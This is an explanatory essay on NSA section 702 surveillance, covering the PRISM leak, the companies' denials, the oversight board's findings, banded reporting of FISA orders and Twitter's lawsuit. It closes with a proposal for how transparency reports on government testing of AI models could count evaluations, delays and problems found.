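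Most of the cooperation between the NSA and internet companies rested on section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. It lets the government compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the rules, typically once a year, but not the individual targets. Under a programme called PRISM, the NSA gets messages from internet companies such as email providers. In "upstream" collection, it gets them from the telecommunications companies whose cables carry internet traffic and phone calls.

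### What outsiders knew before June 2013

The text of section 702 was public from the start, and it outlines the basic structure of the programme, as PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) points out. A careful reader in 2012 could therefore work out that the government had the power to order an email company to hand over a foreigner's messages. The government kept secret which companies had received such orders and how many people the orders affected.

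Evidence of tapped cables had come out much earlier. In January 2006, Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, brought documents about an AT&T building in San Francisco to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Cohn recounts in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA’s ‘Big Brother Machine’* that a cabinet in the building split the signal from fibre-optic cables and sent one copy to a room that only workers with NSA clearance could enter.

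The 2014 report confirmed that the NSA collects from such cables with the companies' help. But Klein had no clearance and did not know what happened to the data inside the room. EFF's *Technician Describes Secret NSA Room at AT&T Facility* (2006) alleged that the NSA could read the email of "anyone and everyone it chooses". The board described a narrower system, in which filters first remove traffic that looks domestic, and only traffic containing a target's identifier, such as an email address, enters government databases. This doesn't prove EFF wrong about 2006, because Klein's room predates section 702.

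Klein's evidence also concerned a source that became the smaller one for internet data. By mid-2011, the NSA was getting 91% of its section 702 internet communications through PRISM, which began after he retired. An outsider who believed everything Klein reported would still not have known about most of that collection.

Lawsuits established very little. EFF used Klein's documents in a case against AT&T, but the 2008 law gave cooperating companies immunity, and the case ended without a finding on whether he was right. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), people whose work involved sensitive international communications challenged section 702. Five justices dismissed the case that February, finding the plaintiffs' fear of surveillance too speculative. The four dissenters thought the likelihood of surveillance was a matter of "commonsense inference", according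 to UC Davis School of Law's *The First of Many Expected Five-Four Rulings at the Supreme Court*. The leak four months later made the dissenters' view look far more realistic, though it did not show that the government had collected these plaintiffs' messages.

Some of the most accurate warnings came from legislators who knew the secrets but could only hint at them. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator on the Intelligence Committee, warned in *Extending FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (Wyden, 2012) of a loophole that could allow "warrantless searches for Americans' communications". The board later confirmed that the NSA, CIA and FBI could search through messages they had already collected to find those of a particular American.

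Senators also asked how many American communications the government had collected. According to *Secret Law*, a timeline of their correspondence, the intelligence director's office answered two of their four questions, and only in a classified attachment. The office objected to the word "loophole" but did not deny the practice, which was a small sign that Wyden was right.

But outsiders could easily apply a guarded warning to the wrong programme. In *Statement of Senator Wyden On Patriot Act Reauthorization*, Wyden (2011) predicted that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn how the government secretly interpreted that law. The Patriot Act was the basis for a programme, separate from section 702, that collected Americans' phone records in bulk. Anyone who thought his warning was about section 702 would have wrongly expected bulk collection there too.

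### The slides and the denials

The PRISM presentation that Snowden leaked had 41 slides, but The Washington Post at first published only four. One described "Collection directly from the servers" of nine internet services, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple, according to Gellman and Poitras (2013), in *Google, Facebook, Apple, Yahoo deny giving NSA direct access to servers*. The newspapers took this literally. The Guardian reported that the NSA had "obtained direct access" to the companies' systems, in a story that Common Dreams reprinted as *NSA Taps in to Systems of Google, Facebook, Apple and others* (2013). *How did mainstream media get the NSA PRISM story so hopelessly wrong?* quotes a stronger claim, that the agency could "unilaterally seize" communications without the companies' consent.

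Page and Drummond (2013), in *What the ...?*, denied that Google had joined any programme that gave the government "direct access to our servers" and wrote that the company had not heard of PRISM until the day before. Apple and Facebook issued similar denials.

According to PCLOB, the FBI sends a company a "selector" on the NSA's behalf, such as an email address. A selector can't be a keyword or a person's name. The company must hand over all messages to and from that address until the government tells it to stop. The slide had therefore overstated the NSA's access, and the companies had truthfully denied a method that the government wasn't using.

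Within a day of the leak, Liedtke (2013), in *Denials in surveillance program require decoding*, pointed out that the companies' statements could all be technically true even if they were handing over data under secret orders. A company might not know the NSA's code name for the programme, and one with no "back door" might provide access another way. The law also barred companies from disclosing the orders, so they could deny an exaggerated claim much more easily than they could give an accurate account.

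KUNC's *Tech Giants Deny Granting NSA 'Direct Access' To Servers* (2013) relays a New York Times report that Google and Facebook had discussed building secure portals, in some cases on company servers, where they would deposit data for the government to retrieve. A company lawyer could honestly deny that this was direct access, even though an NSA analyst might well call it that.

A company's denial is useful evidence only if the company would have written something different if the broader allegation were true. Google could have denied direct access whether it was handing over data from ten accounts or ten thousand. Microsoft's statement was more informative because it described the company's practice. Microsoft said it complied only with binding orders, and only with requests about "specific accounts or identifiers", which is close to the board's description of selectors. Google also denied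 disclosing data on the scale of an order to the phone company Verizon for millions of call records. The board's finding that PRISM was not a bulk programme supports that denial.

The Post's corrections had mixed results. *More NSA and FBI Collection* (Bennett, 2013) preserves the original opening, which described analysts tracking "a person's movements and contacts over time". The revised version refers to foreign targets, which is more accurate. But the Post also deleted its claim that the companies "participate knowingly", as The Next Web (2013) reported. The denials had persuaded the paper to remove a claim that was largely true, since a company that receives a written order and hands over the messages knows that it is taking part, even if it has never heard of PRISM.

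The list of companies was also a poor guide to how much each one supplied. According to the speaker's notes, 98% of PRISM's output came from Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, which left about 2% for Apple, Facebook, AOL and the chat service Paltalk combined.

### What the oversight board added

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an independent federal agency whose five members can see classified information. It had made section 702 a priority in March 2013, three months before the leak, so it might have investigated without it. But senators asked the board for an unclassified report only after the leak, and intelligence agencies then declassified many facts so the board could publish them.

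Some of those facts corrected press reports. The Post had reported that analysts needed only 51% confidence that a target was foreign. The board called this inaccurate, since analysts had to consult several sources and get approval from two senior colleagues. A Justice Department review found that 0.4% of targeting decisions had wrongly selected an American or someone in the United States. The board also reported that the program had an estimated 89,138 targets in 2013 and was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year by 2011.

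Common Dreams' *Flawed Oversight Board Report Endorses NSA's General Warrants* (2014) rejected the oversight board's legal analysis but credited its report with giving the public "much needed information".

However, the board could not identify the companies in PRISM because their names were still classified. It also had no estimate of how many Americans' communications the NSA collected, a figure senators had wanted in 2012. The executive branch said it could not produce one, partly because officials would have to read private messages to work out who was American.

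The report may have left out a whole use of the programme. emptywheel's *In Advance of USA Freedom and CISA Fights, PCLOB Pretends Section 702* (2014) points out that the report never mentions "cyber", although the transcript of the board's public hearing gives a malicious hacker as an example of someone whose name the government might share. This is only slight evidence of an undisclosed use, but outsiders could spot the gap because they could compare the report with a public transcript.

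An overseer with access to secrets may still misunderstand them. The surveillance court misunderstood upstream collection for more than two years because the government had not made clear that the NSA's equipment could capture bundles of messages, some unrelated to any target. Once the court understood this, it found part of the programme unconstitutional. An oversight board can also lose its members. In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without a quorum.

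### Reporting in bands

Companies had a strong reason to publish figures on FISA orders, because exaggerated accounts of surveillance could drive away their customers. They were lobbying for permission within about a week of the leak, according to Reason's *Tech Giants Lobby for Permission to Reveal Data on Government Surveillance Orders*. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Yahoo and LinkedIn took the matter to the surveillance court, and the Justice Department settled with them in January 2014. The settlement allowed them to report each type of demand in bands of 1,000, or all demands together in bands of 250.

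The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 wrote this approach into law and added two more options. It covers FISA orders and national security letters, which let the FBI demand customer records without a judge's approval.

| Width of band | Frequency | What the company may separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Every six months | Letters, orders for content, and orders for other data by legal authority |
| 500 | Every six months | Letters, orders for content, and orders for other data |
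| 250 | Every six months | Nothing: one total for all demands |
| 100 | Every year | Nothing: one total for all demands |

Under each option, the company may also report how many customer accounts or other selectors the demands targeted. It must choose one option, and using the narrowest bands means giving less detail about the types of demand.

Suppose an email company with 200 million accounts reports 0 to 499 orders for content and 0 to 499 targeted accounts in six months. Its customers learn that the orders targeted at most about one account in 400,000, which rules out mass surveillance of the company's users through these orders. But they can't tell whether there were any orders at all, and the published figure would stay the same if the number of targeted accounts rose from 4 to 400. The figure also leaves out the people who wrote to those accounts. If each of 499 targets had corresponded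 with 50 different people, the government could hold messages from almost 25,000 others.

The band for accounts is much more informative when the number is large. If the company reported 30,000 to 30,499 accounts, readers would know the total to within 2%. Readers would still learn little from the number of orders, because a single section 702 order can cover many selectors.

A company that has never received a secret demand is free to say so. If a company instead reports a band that starts at zero, that is some evidence that it has received at least one, perhaps years ago. The rules also delay disclosure. With bands of 500 or 1,000, figures on FISA orders appear at least six months after the period they cover, and a company must wait 540 days before it counts the first order for a new service. A company could therefore launch a messaging app, start handing over its users' messages and leave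 this out of its reports for almost 18 months.

Outsiders can't check the companies' totals against the government's either. The government estimates that it targeted 89,138 people, counting someone with two targeted email addresses once. A company counts both addresses and includes surveillance under other parts of FISA.

### Twitter's challenge

Twitter, which was not on the PRISM slide, wanted to publish exactly how many demands of each type it had received in the second half of 2013, including zeros. The government said the figures were classified, and Twitter sued in October 2014, arguing that the limits violated its right to free speech.

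A federal judge in California ruled against Twitter in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in March 2023. The appeals court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a restriction on speech, but accepted that exact figures could help foreign adversaries work out which services the government was watching and when its attention shifted. The judges relied partly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers were not allowed to see. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, when the figures were ten years old.

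The security argument is plausible for a small service. If its reported count went from zero to one, a spy who had just opened an account there might guess that they were the target. The argument is much weaker for old totals from a company with hundreds of millions of users, and outsiders can't judge whether the secret evidence addressed that difference.

### What a report on model reviews would have to count

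Surveillance is fairly easy to count because it rests on written orders that a company's lawyers must process. Companies had some room to resist, and Apple held out for more than five years after Microsoft joined PRISM, according to Gellman and Poitras, but each order that arrived could still be counted. AI testing often involves no such order, since it is at least officially voluntary and an important request may be made by phone. Tests also vary far more in depth than orders for an account's messages do.

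The bands used to report surveillance requests would reveal almost nothing about testing. CAISI's roughly 40 evaluations, across every developer and almost two years, would all fall in the lowest band, 0 to 499. Bands are also harder to justify for testing, because few attackers would benefit from learning that CAISI had tested three of a company's models instead of two. A useful report would give exact numbers for each model. Like a CAISI register, it would state how long each agency had for testing and which safeguards were off, and it would count the problems that testers found and the developer fixed before release. It would also count how many times officials asked the developer, including by phone, to delay, restrict or withhold the model, and how often the developer agreed.

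The count of problems would need a short description beside it, because one universal jailbreak can matter more than a dozen minor flaws. Without the description, a developer could also look safer only because its testers grouped their findings into fewer reports.

Developers would have to delay publishing some information, since a report could reveal that an unreleased model exists. The developer could publish the entry when it releases the model, or after a fixed period such as the 540 days in the surveillance law, whichever comes first. Without that deadline, a prototype that was never released would never appear in the figures.

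CAISI and the developers would also need to use the same definitions. If a developer counted every version of a model and CAISI counted the whole family once, their totals would differ even if both were honest. With shared definitions, outsiders would know from a discrepancy that one of them had left something out.
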